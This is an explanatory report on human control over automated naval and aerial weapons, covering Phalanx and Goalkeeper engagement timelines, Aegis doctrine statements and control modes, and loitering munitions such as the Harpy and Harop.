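People make most of their decisions before any missile appears. They switch the gun on, load it, and choose the mode, and they can adjust the minimum and maximum speeds of the contacts it will engage. Raising the minimum speed excludes more slow aircraft but could also let a slow missile through. These settings have no effect if the crew leaves the gun on standby, as the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

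In automatic mode the supervisor also has an override that makes the gun break off from a target. The supervisor can use it to prevent an attack before the gun opens fire, or to cut one short afterwards. A burst of 100 rounds lasts 1.3 seconds at the top rate of fire, so a supervisor who reacts only on hearing the gun will probably be too late to stop the first burst.

No public figures show how often crews used each mode in 2013. SIPRI assumed that close-in weapons normally run with a human on the loop, because they are the last line of defence, but it warned that there was too little information on the rules for using them for a detailed comparison. A captain who selects automatic mode agrees in advance to destroy whatever meets the conditions, without knowing what that will be.

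### How many seconds the crew has

Phalanx has an automatic mode because anti-ship missiles are fast. The Navy's training manual lists slower types at Mach 0.9 and faster ones at Mach 2 or more. At sea level, Mach 0.9 is about 300 metres a second and Mach 2 is about 680.

Many of these missiles also fly just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them. Allowing for a slight bending of the waves in the atmosphere, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can detect an object is roughly

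4.1 × (√*a* + √*m*)

where *a* is the height of the antenna above the sea and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. For an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.1 × (3.9 + 2.2), or about 25 kilometres. The same antenna could in principle detect a missile flying at 3,000 metres from 240 kilometres away. By flying low, the missile takes away about nine-tenths of the ship's warning, however powerful the radar.

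The table gives the time left before impact at each stage, assuming that the missile flies straight at the ship and nothing stops it.

| Stage | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 680 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile comes over the radar horizon | 25 km | 83 s | 37 s |
| Phalanx search radar detects it | 18.5 km | 62 s | 27 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.1 km | 30 s | 13 s |
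| Missile reaches the farthest distance a bullet can fly | 5.5 km | 18 s | 8 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.6 km | 12 s | 5 s |
| Missile enters maximum effective range | 1.49 km | 5 s | 2 s |

The distances are approximate and come from public references, since the Navy treats the gun's real range as classified. The 5.5-kilometre figure is an outer limit for a barrel pointing up at 45 degrees, and the gun would be unlikely to hit a missile near the water at that distance. But the table agrees with the training manual, which gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. In the table, the time from first detection by the Phalanx to opening fire is 50 seconds for the slower missile and 22 for the faster one.

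A supervisor has less time than that to prevent a mistake. The missile flies 5.5 kilometres between the tracking radar locking on and the gun firing, which takes 18 seconds at the lower speed and 8 at the higher. That is plenty of time to press a button, but very little to find out whether an unexplained contact is a missile or a friendly pilot who is off course.

In manual mode, the operator's response takes up some of the same seconds. If the "recommend fire" signal appears when the missile is 3,600 metres away and the operator takes three seconds to read it and respond, the slower missile will be 2,700 metres away, and the gun can still fire for several seconds. The faster one will be 1,560 metres away. The first bullets will meet it less than a second later, within a kilometre of the ship, where even a wrecked missile may have enough momentum to strike the hull. A crew can reasonably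 use manual mode against a single slow missile, but using it against a fast one makes the gun much less effective.

The missile's speed limits how long a Phalanx supervisor has to override the gun. In his report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns blamed the weakness of such overrides partly on how fast machines decide, but the supervisor would be hardly better off if the Phalanx's computer took a full second to decide. Heyns also worried that supervisors cannot tell what a machine's decision is based on. That applies less to the Phalanx, which uses a handful of fixed conditions that any operator can learn.

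The magazine holds only 1,550 rounds, enough for 15 bursts of 100. They last 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute, or 31 seconds at 3,000. The crew then has to reload, which took 10 to 30 minutes on the original version and takes less than five on later ones. The gun can shoot at only one target at a time. Two supersonic missiles arriving together would both cross the last 1,490 metres in about two seconds, and a single mount would probably not stop both.

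A Phalanx was not always in working order. Availability was between 72 and 81 per cent in fiscal years 1997 to 1999, according to a Navy readiness database cited by NavWeaps.

### Boats, helicopters and the infrared camera

The original Phalanx was designed for fast targets in the air. Its radar processing removes echoes from objects that barely move, such as islands and waves. This can also remove a hovering helicopter or a small boat. The Navy changed this with the Block 1B version, which it tried aboard the frigate USS *Underwood* in 1999 and first put into operation on another frigate in 2000.

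Block 1B has an infrared camera on the side of the dome. The camera works day and night, and a video tracker keeps the gun pointed at an object in the picture. The Navy also lengthened the barrels to reduce bullet scatter. The gun could now engage boats, helicopters, slow aircraft and floating mines, and the camera helped it follow missiles more accurately.

These new targets called for a person to decide whether to fire. Many small boats that approach a warship are fishing or carrying passengers, and the same boat can be harmless one day and full of explosives the next. A rule based on direction and speed would be poor at telling harmless boats from dangerous ones. An archived 2004 U.S. Navy fact file describes the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft but calls Block 1B a "man-in-the-loop system" against small boats, helicopters and small aircraft. The machine tracks the target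 and aims the gun, and the operator can look at the target on a screen before deciding whether to shoot.

Boats are also slow enough for the ship's crew to call them on the radio, fire a warning shot and watch how they respond. A boat at 40 knots, or 21 metres a second, needs almost three minutes to cover the 3,600 metres that a supersonic missile crosses in five seconds.

The 2004 fact file is the clearest public statement that a person decides in these cases. The current fact file, the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, last updated in 2021, adds drones to the list of targets and omits the phrase about a man in the loop. The omission may be only editorial, but it leaves the present rule uncertain.

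People were possible targets long before the camera arrived. Automatic mode has covered aircraft as well as missiles since 1980, when nearly every military aircraft had a pilot. Automatic fire at aircraft was tolerable because few of them have an innocent reason to fly fast and low straight at a warship. The C-RAM, the version of the gun that guards army bases, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI thought the main reason was the greater danger on land of harming bystanders or hitting the wrong target.

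### Goalkeeper and the Type 730

Other navies developed similar systems. The Dutch Goalkeeper, which dates from 1979, also combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a Gatling gun. Once someone activates it, it detects and destroys a target by itself, then picks the next one. It uses a heavier gun than the Phalanx, the seven-barrelled 30 mm weapon of the American A-10 attack aircraft. The gun fires 70 rounds a second, so its 1,190 rounds last 17 seconds.

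The Goalkeeper reportedly needs 5.5 seconds from detecting a Mach 2 missile to destroying it. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and finishes at 300 metres. At Mach 2, the firing lasts less than two seconds and uses about 120 rounds, and the missile would have been only about four kilometres away when the radar first detected it. The sequence is too short for a person to usefully take part, except by switching the gun on beforehand.

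Unlike the Phalanx, the Goalkeeper has an identification friend or foe (IFF) function, which it uses to rule out friendly aircraft. The task was therefore not too fast for IFF, and leaving it off the Phalanx was a design choice. The Dutch navy has since fitted the Goalkeeper with new cameras, computers and software, and the upgraded gun passed its sea trials in 2018.

China's Type 730 entered service in 2003. It has seven 30 mm barrels, fires up to 5,800 rounds a minute, and carries its radar and computer on the gun mount. The older Russian AK-630 has its radar separate from the gun, which reportedly makes it slower to react. According to published accounts, a human supervises the Type 730, but these accounts do not explain how its program recognises a threat. Its successor, the Type 1130, has 11 barrels and fires more than 10,000 rounds a minute. Chinese television said it stopped 96 per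 cent of missiles at speeds up to Mach 4, but gave no test data that outsiders could check.

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems, which can detect, track and rank incoming threats and, in some modes, attack them. The total includes large land-based missile batteries as well as ships' guns.

### Loose descriptions in 2012 and 2013

The reports that brought the Phalanx into the debate over killer robots contained several errors about it. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the Phalanx responds to a threat with two six-barrelled guns. This mistake probably came from a page it cited, the Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, which describes a system of "two 20mm gun mounts". Each mount has a single gun, and according to Military Periscope's *20-mm Mk 15 Phalanx CIWS*, the Navy counts all the Phalanx guns on a ship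 as one Mk 15 system. Frigates usually had one gun, cruisers and destroyers two, and aircraft carriers three or four.

The Phalanx follows its outgoing bullets by radar. The FAS page also describes it, incorrectly, as following them by their "incoming noise signature".

Heyns mentioned the Phalanx only on "Aegis-class cruisers", a class that does not exist. By 2013 the gun was on most kinds of American warship, many supply ships and the ships of more than 20 other navies.

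The UN list's omissions are a more important problem. Heyns's sentence on what the gun does matches, word for word, the first half of a sentence in the Navy's 2004 fact file, but leaves out the second half, about the man in the loop. Heyns did not mention manual mode either, so anyone relying on the list would have thought that the Phalanx always fired by itself.

Human Rights Watch quoted its list of functions from a Navy sentence that also contains an error. The sentence calls the Phalanx the "only deployed close-in weapon system" able to perform them all autonomously, but the Goalkeeper had been doing so for decades. The claim still appears in the Navy's 2021 fact file and in *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)*, a 2024 brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems.

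### The Phalanx in 2026

The Phalanx is still in service, and all the US Navy's guns are now Block 1B. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy's weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, calls it the fleet's standard point defence and the most widely deployed weapon of its kind. The gun's manufacturer puts the number built at more than 850, for 24 nations, while NavWeaps had already put the total at about 900 by 2007.

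The Navy has linked many of the guns to Aegis and has reused the mount for other weapons. One of these, SeaRAM, keeps the Phalanx's radars and camera but replaces the gun with a launcher for short-range missiles. These reach farther than the gun's 20 mm bullets, which people have long doubted can stop a modern missile far enough from the ship. The gun can still be useful when other defences miss. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile (Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*).

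Ships still face anti-ship missiles, and now they also face cheap drones. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reported that USS *Spruance* destroyed four cruise missiles and twelve drones during its 2026 deployment to the Middle East. A destroyer has longer-range missiles to use first, so these figures do not measure how well the Phalanx performs.

To defend against drones, the Navy is adding the Mk 38 Mod 4, a gun that leaves more decisions to people than the Phalanx does. It combines a 30 mm cannon with a heavy machine gun, and at least one destroyer had it by September 2026, according to *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick, 2026). It is remote-controlled, and the Navy has ordered 22, according to *The US Navy Is Upgrading Its Destroyer Deck Guns* (Kantor, 2026). An operator has more time to respond to a drone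 than to a missile. A Shahed drone flies at about 50 metres a second and takes 72 seconds to cover the last 3,600 metres, while a subsonic missile takes 12.

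## How does the Aegis system choose what to shoot at?

On American cruisers and destroyers with the Aegis combat system, people at consoles normally pick each target and order each missile launch. The captain can also switch on rules the crew wrote beforehand, which tell the computer how to respond to any contact that meets certain conditions. At the most automatic setting, the computer launches a missile unless someone stops it.

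Such a rule can do more harm on Aegis than on the Phalanx gun, because Aegis missiles reach far beyond the gun's few kilometres, into airspace that airliners and friendly pilots use every day.

### The parts of a combat system

According to *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992), a combat system includes a ship's radars, weapons, communication links, computers, displays and operators. Just after the Second World War, each sensor and weapon worked separately, and sailors learned to coordinate them by hand. Manual coordination was too slow for radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons, because only a computer could keep adjusting the radar and the missile to each other.

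The U.S. Navy designed Aegis to defend aircraft carriers against Soviet ships and bombers that could launch many anti-ship missiles at almost the same time. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis missile defence programme, described this origin in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a 2021 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The cruiser *Ticonderoga* carried the first system to sea in 1983. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) counts 22 cruisers and 62 destroyers with Aegis. The last of those destroyers joined the fleet in October 2012, so the total was about the same in 2013.

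The main parts are:

- The SPY radar, whose flat antennas stay still while it steers its beams electronically. It can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets.
- Command and Decision, the computer that combines reports from the ship's sensors and applies the crew's rules.
- The Weapon Control System, which calculates when to launch and where the missile will meet its target.
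- The launchers, the missiles, and smaller radars called illuminators that help guide some of the missiles.
- The consoles and large screens in the combat information centre.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Aegis has fitted much of that description since 1983, although the paper presents such software as a change brought about by artificial intelligence.

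### One contact, from echo to launch

Once the radar's echoes form a track, Command and Decision combines it with data from other sensors so that an aircraft detected by two sensors appears on the screen only once. By then the computer has the contact's position, height, course and speed, and a record of whether it has sent a friendly reply to the ship's identification signal (IFF). A contact that moves like an aircraft and returns a US military code is probably an American military aircraft.

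People can also use clues that are harder to express as a code or a speed. Druggan told CSIS that two aircraft flying close together far from any airport are probably not airliners. Neither, probably, is a contact that makes a turn so sharp it might tear an airliner's wings off. Druggan gave these as examples of what artificial intelligence could bring to an operator's attention.

If the crew decides the contact is a threat, the Weapon Control System works out where to send a missile. Like a gun's computer, it predicts the target's path, and it allows for small errors in the radar measurements, the ship's position and the missile's flight.

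Aegis also matches weapons to targets. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops the software, explained some of the choices in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. The ship can fire a long-range missile early, or save it and use a shorter-range one later. Many of its missiles need an illuminator to point a radar beam at the target during the last part of the flight, so they can home in on the reflection. A destroyer has three illuminators and a cruiser has four, and the computer has to share them among the missiles in the air.

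The crew can order the missile to destroy itself after launch, which gives an Aegis supervisor a chance to correct a mistake. A Phalanx supervisor can only try to prevent mistakes, because the crew has no way to destroy bullets after firing them.

### How the crew writes a rule

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that an operator loads into Command and Decision. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, lists the properties that a statement can test:

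- the contact's range, bearing and height
- its course and speed, whether it is approaching, and how close to the ship it will pass if it keeps going
- its identity, if the crew or the computer has assigned one
- its IFF reply
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water

Montgomery took the list from a 1987 article in an engineering journal, so the method was decades old by 2013. The method lets a crew exclude friendly aircraft or a busy air route, which the published Phalanx conditions don't do.

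Crews also have doctrine for identifying contacts and for displaying them. In principle, one rule could label a contact hostile and another could make the system fire at it because of that label. A person who relied on the label would be relying on the first rule, whether or not anyone had checked it.

The fullest public account of who writes the statements is in *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018). Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Months before a ship deploys, a board of its officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the expected missions and the weapons the ship may face, then drafts statements for the captain's approval. A destroyer going to the Persian Gulf might carry different statements from one going to the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently.

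When the ship arrives, the crew runs the statements with the weapons disabled to find out whether anything in the area would trigger them. If the statements are ready and tested, the crew can activate one, or a whole package, in seconds. Only the captain has the authority to order this, but he or she can delegate it in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. Galluch was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no weapons doctrine active.

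The Army's Patriot worked differently in 2003. Its operators could choose among a few modes, but other people had written the rules for those modes years earlier.

### Four control modes

Each weapons statement specifies how much the computer does when a contact matches. Scharre describes three levels of automation in addition to manual control.

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do | Human role |
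|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the contact and carries out the crew's commands | Choose the target, direct each step and fire | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Finish preparing the shot, decide and fire | In the loop |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a positive action before the missile launches | In the loop |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and launches | Nothing further, but can stop the attack | On the loop |

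The official account is less clear about the third mode. Druggan called it "auto" and told CSIS that the system processes the attack all the way to pushing the button, and "in some cases can push the button". Scharre says explicitly that a person must still act. The two accounts may differ because crews can set up the mode in more than one way, since Druggan added that they can choose whether to keep a person in the loop at the end. Druggan and Scharre agree that Auto-Special can fire by itself.

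A ship can use several modes at once. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. So it is misleading to call the whole system autonomous because one of its settings is. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) makes the same point about military systems in general.

Galluch's team demonstrated all four modes to Scharre on a simulator. In manual mode, the sailors launched a missile well under a minute after receiving the target. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds.

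Manual mode was already so fast that Galluch argued for automation mainly because of the number of threats a crew might face at once. A watch of ten or twelve people can handle one or two missiles, but if several arrive from different directions while it is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats, somebody may miss one. Crews therefore prepare "non-saturation" statements for when they can examine each contact and "saturation" statements for attacks that would overwhelm them. Auto-Special is meant for a saturation attack.

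### The firing key

Even in Auto-Special, the ship can't fire a missile until someone turns a key. The key controls a Fire Inhibit Switch, which physically cuts off the voltage the weapons need to fire. A red light means the weapons are disabled, and a green light means they can fire.

During the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until a simulated threat appeared. The officer then turned it to green, the computer fired, and the officer turned it back to red. Montgomery concludes that this practice puts a human in the loop, even though Aegis can operate with a human only supervising.

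That is true when an officer examines a contact and turns the key to attack it. But the key enables the weapons without picking a target. While the light is green, the computer can fire at any contact that matches an active Auto-Special statement, including one that nobody has looked at. Turning the key for every missile in a large raid would bring back the delay that the mode is meant to remove, so the officer would probably leave it at green and would then be on the loop.

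### The same contact under two rules

The Navy does not publish its statements, so the numbers below are invented. A "watch" statement covers ordinary days, and a "raid" statement covers a mass attack. Suppose the radar picks up an unidentified contact 45 kilometres away.

| Property | The contact | Watch statement (Semi-Auto) | Raid statement (Auto-Special) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Air | Air | Air |
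| Range | 45 km and falling | Under 60 km | Under 30 km |
| Course | Straight at the ship | Approaching | Will pass within 2 km |
| Speed | 270 m/s | Over 150 m/s | Over 250 m/s |
| Height | 60 m | Any | Under 100 m |
| IFF | No reply | No friendly reply | No friendly reply |

If only the watch statement is active, the contact matches it immediately. The computer prepares part of the shot and waits. The contact would take 167 seconds to reach the ship, so operators have time to radio it and ask nearby ships and aircraft about it. If a pilot answers convincingly, the operators don't fire.

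If only the raid statement is active and the key is at green, the system does nothing for the first 56 seconds. When the contact comes within 30 kilometres, it meets the last condition and the computer launches a missile within seconds. The crew could have used those 56 seconds to investigate, but in a real raid they would probably be busy with other contacts. The rule may have saved the ship if the contact is a missile, but if it is a friendly jet with a broken IFF unit, the crew has to notice the mistake and destroy their own missile before it hits the jet.

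Small changes in the contact's behaviour would change the result. If the jet climbed to 120 metres before coming within range, it would no longer match the raid statement. A real missile flying at 240 metres a second would not match either, so the crew would need another statement or a person to deal with it. If both statements were active, the contact would match both at 30 kilometres, and the response would depend on how the software ranked them. Crews test their packages partly to see how the statements overlap.

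### Ships without Aegis

American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships use a different system, the Ship Self-Defense System. It connects equipment that was designed to work separately, including search radars, receivers that detect enemy radar signals, the IFF equipment, a short-range missile launcher, the Phalanx and decoy launchers. It is useful because it coordinates this equipment. It doesn't improve the performance of any individual piece, according to the Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar*.

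The software combines the sensors' reports into shared tracks, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them. The crew can limit it to making recommendations, so that it displays "recommend engage" and an operator decides. In automatic mode it can fire the weapons, jam an incoming missile's radar, launch decoys, or do several of these at once.

If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, automatically launching a decoy wastes the decoy, but automatically firing a missile may kill the pilot. A crew could therefore reasonably automate decoys and still decide for itself when to fire weapons, although the training text doesn't explain whether the system allows this.

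The system also uses IFF information to build its tracks, which the Phalanx does not do on its own. Connecting a gun to a larger system can therefore make the gun less likely to attack friendly forces, even if people get no more time to decide.

### When does the human decide?

If a captain approves an Auto-Special statement in March and activates it one morning in June, the ship may fire that afternoon at a matching contact that nobody specifically chose. Whether a person controlled that attack depends on whether approving a description of a target counts as choosing the target.

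Galluch told Scharre the aim is that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In his view, an active statement carries out a decision the captain has already made. Scharre largely agrees. He argues that Aegis automation reflects the intentions of the captain who uses it, while Patriot's reflected those of its designers. The Navy also holds the captain accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship, and Druggan told CSIS that officers "can't blame the algorithm for a mishap".

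Deciding early can also lead to better decisions, because a board with months to prepare can study air routes and discuss mistakes, which a sailor with half a minute can't. Scharre believes that an Aegis system following a well-written statement would not have fired on Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 on its captain's order.

Montgomery adds that keeping a person in the loop can make a ship's defences too slow. The paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea. The firing key is off and the crew must approve each shot, as is normal in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship before its defences can stop them. The story shows why a captain might prefer to decide in advance, though it is not evidence that this would happen.

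A rule also covers contacts that its writers never imagined, which weakens this defence. The captain may have been thinking of a missile when approving the rule, but the computer checks only speed, height and the other listed properties. Testing the rule when the ship arrives reduces the risk by showing how it responds to local traffic. But Scharre points out that the crew can test it only in peacetime, and that in wartime aircraft would behave differently and an enemy might try to exploit it.

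The Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed did not fully trust the system to fire under supervision alone, partly because they did not understand how the statements interacted. They also knew that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar show contacts that don't exist or miss ones that do. The Navy's strict accountability gives captains a strong reason to be careful, but a captain can take responsibility for a rule without being able to predict everything it will do.

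Aegis in Auto-Special is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if the arrangement is called human control. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, also counts weapons that strike prespecified kinds of target within limits people have set. American policy permits such weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that it has never required a human in the loop. Montgomery complains that "appropriate" remains undefined.

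How much control the captain has probably depends on how narrow the rule is and how long it stays active. Almost nothing except a missile flies at twice the speed of sound ten metres above the sea, so a captain who activates a rule for such objects during an attack knows nearly as much about the target as someone approving the shot would. A rule against any approaching aircraft that gives no friendly reply could also match an airliner with a broken transponder. If that rule stayed active for a week, the captain would have approved it knowing very little about the aircraft it eventually hit.

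Ballistic missiles are the easiest targets to decide on in advance, because they fly through space and carry no passengers. *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a 2009 thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, proposed that a computer should check and enforce the rules of engagement, and that people should only be able to override it. The thesis described a proposed system, not Aegis itself. Its argument about speed would apply to many other weapons, but aircraft with people aboard are much easier to attack by mistake.

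ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American AI policy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Aegis is a partial exception, because its crews keep rewriting the rules. But they can't redesign the radar or the software that applies those rules, both of which also affect what the ship attacks.

### Aegis since 2013

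An Aegis captain in 2013 could almost certainly use doctrine statements much as Scharre later described, since the method appears in both the 1987 article and Scharre's 2018 book. The ships varied more then than they do now. Druggan recalled that the Navy had about 13 versions of the software around 2009 and had reduced them to three main ones by 2021. Older versions could defend against either aircraft or ballistic missiles, but not both at once. A version called Baseline 9 removed this limit.

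Heyns's 2013 list of automated weapons left out Aegis. The omission was significant because Aegis could also fire without further approval, and at much longer range than the Phalanx. ARI's 2026 report lists Aegis alongside the Phalanx, Patriot and weapons like the Harpy.

Since then, the Navy has updated the software more often. By 2021 Baseline 9 ships got two significant upgrades a year, and in 2024 the Navy sent destroyers new software based on attacks in the Red Sea (Eckstein, 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*). Lockheed Martin has also been adding explanations to the computer's recommendations, such as probabilities or reasons for choosing a weapon. Calabrese told The War Zone that these would help operators who wanted to overrule the system, but also that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". Calabrese works for the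 manufacturer, and Galluch's sailors managed a manual launch in under a minute, so the remark is better read as being about large or very fast attacks.

*The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, reports that machine learning now speeds up radar signal processing and helps separate possible threats, such as small drones, from background noise. The laboratory is also working to merge Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System into one system for different kinds of ship.

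The newest equipment mostly improves what ships can detect. The destroyers *Chung-Hoon* and *James E. Williams* completed upgrades that included a new electronic warfare system (Seapower Magazine, 2026, *Navy Completes USS Chung-Hoon, James E. Williams Modernizations*). In October 2026, *Pinckney* became the first destroyer to enter Phase Two of the DDG MOD 2.0 modernization, which adds the more sensitive SPY-6 radar (Johnston, 2026, *First U.S. Navy Destroyer Enters Phase Two of DDG MOD 2.0 Modernization*).

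None of these announcements mentions a change to the four control modes, and Watermolen still describes operators selecting the weapon. But better radar processing can change what the ship shoots at even if nobody edits a doctrine statement. A statement applies only to contacts that the radar reports, and machine learning now helps determine which echoes count as contacts. A captain can read a rule such as "faster than 250 metres a second" but can't inspect a learned filter in the same way. After an update, the same rule might apply to contacts that the ship would previously have ignored, which gives crews another reason to test their statements with the key at red.

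## Which flying weapons found their own targets?

In 2013 the clearest example was the Israeli Harpy, a small propeller-driven aircraft that patrols an area for hours, finds a radar and dives on it. People choose the area and the types of radar before launch, but the Harpy selects the individual radar, which they may not know is there. Its crew cannot call off an attack after launch, whereas an Aegis crew can destroy its own missile in flight.

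Britain also had a missile that could search for armoured vehicles by itself, and the United States had once fielded one that searched for ships. The sensors on such weapons were often no more advanced than those on an ordinary guided missile. The weapons differed from ordinary missiles mainly in how long they searched, how large an area they covered and what else they might find there.

### How a Harpy attacks

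Anti-aircraft missile batteries need radar to find and follow aircraft, so an air force that destroys the radars can fly much more safely. Israel destroyed radars in its 1982 war in Lebanon using decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar signals. SIPRI traces the Harpy to that experience. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches or waits over an area and then dives on a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) first flew it in 1989. It weighs 135 kilograms, including a 32-kilogram warhead, and is launched from the sealed canister that stores it.

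According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, one truck carries 18 of these canisters, and a battery of three trucks can launch 54 Harpies in one coordinated attack. The crew plans the mission in a ground control station and programs each weapon with a route and a patrol area. Just before launch, a radar simulator tests whether the seeker, the sensor in the nose, is working.

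A rocket pushes the Harpy out of its canister, and the weapon flies through its waypoints to the patrol area. There, the seeker searches for radar signals ahead and to both sides. When the seeker receives a signal, the computer compares it with a target library, a stored set of hostile radar signatures. Receivers of this kind generally compare features such as frequency, pulse length and the number of pulses per second, though IAI has not published the Harpy's criteria. The program also ranks the threats it finds.

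If the signal matches, the Harpy steers towards the radar in a nearly vertical dive. The warhead explodes just above the radar, to do the most damage to the antenna and what Defense Update calls "surrounding facilities". If the radar's crew switches it off during the dive, the Harpy can break off and resume its patrol. If the Harpy finds no radar, it destroys itself over an area its own crew picked in advance.

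The Harpy performs every step of the detect-to-engage sequence except the last, checking the damage, because it is destroyed in the explosion. Scharre and Horowitz class it as a weapon with a human out of the loop.

Scharre and Horowitz give the Harpy a maximum range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. Flying to an area 150 kilometres away at top speed would take 49 minutes and leave almost two hours for the search. Some references list a range of only 200 kilometres, perhaps because they count only the distance to the patrol area. SIPRI gives a flight time of nine hours for a later version, the Harpy NG.

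Defense Update lists Israel, Turkey, South Korea, China and India as users of the Harpy. The Wall Street Journal's *Meet the New Robot Army* (2018) counts five buyers, possibly including Israel, and adds that China has reportedly copied the weapon. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005) reports that Israel had sold China about 100 Harpies by 1999 for $55 million to $70 million, or roughly $550,000 to $700,000 each.

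That sale led to a dispute with Washington after Harpy components went back to Israel in 2004. Israel said the work was part of the original deal, while American officials suspected an upgrade. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* reports that they particularly feared new sensors that might find a radar even when it was off. The obvious defence against a Harpy is to switch the radar off, but a battery that does this cannot use that radar to aim at aircraft, so Harpies overhead can be useful to an air force even if they never attack.

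### The Harop and its operator

A person chooses the target for IAI's next weapon of this type, the Harop, using its camera and satellite link. Flight International described it as a bigger, improved Harpy with a 23-kilogram warhead, and said its operator could select targets throughout a six-hour flight. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) lists a flight time of nine hours.

The Harop, a drone that attacks by flying into its target, can fly its route and search pattern by itself. An operator in a control shelter watches the video and, according to IAI, chooses exactly when to attack. SIPRI found that the operator of such a weapon can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, then order the weapon to resume circling or destroy itself. The Harop therefore has a human in the loop, as a Reaper does.

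SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the Harop also had a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. IAI's documents make this doubtful. The Harop brochure lists a camera but no seeker that homes in on radar signals, and describes the attack as "man-in-the-loop". IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes the Mini Harpy, a smaller weapon, as the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. If that is true, the standard Harop cannot home in on radar signals, although IAI may have built other versions.

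The Harop can attack more kinds of targets than the Harpy, even with a person in the loop. The Harpy can attack only things that emit a matching signal, whereas a Harop operator can attack almost anything the camera shows. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with operators in the loop. The six targets included a bus full of volunteers, which a Harpy could not have found, as well as artillery and a runway.

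### Homing on a target and searching for one

The United States has a missile for attacking radars, the HARM, whose seeker is similar to the Harpy's. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a HARM flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. That is too short to search for a radar, so someone has to launch it at a particular radar they already know about, or the missile is wasted. A Harpy can search for hours, so its crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar.

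The same was true of the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the noise of ships. It ran straight for 400 metres before its underwater microphones began steering it. The submarine commander had to find a ship and aim at it, and the microphones only corrected the aim.

Some critics reply that a homing weapon also selects its target, since its seeker locks on to whatever it finds. Scharre and Horowitz answer that by this definition autonomous weapons have existed for about 75 years, so the debate over them would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". That shows only that the definition is inconvenient, not that it is wrong. Their better argument is about what the person launching the weapon knows. Someone who launches a HARM has chosen a particular radar to destroy, while someone who launches a Harpy has chosen only the types of radar and the area to search.

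They also concede that a loitering munition's sensor and program may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's. The two therefore differ in degree. A missile that searches a small area for a few seconds may find only the target its crew intended, but the longer it searches, the more likely it is to find something else.

In 2017 SIPRI called Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone the only guided missile in service that could select its own targets. Its operator can assign it an area and a type of target instead of one vehicle, but must first judge whether civilians or friendly forces may be in that area. SIPRI reports that the missile uses high-resolution radar images to look for armoured vehicles and reject cars, buses and buildings. Several Brimstones fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle. The operator can instead choose the target and guide the missile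 to it with a laser.

### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

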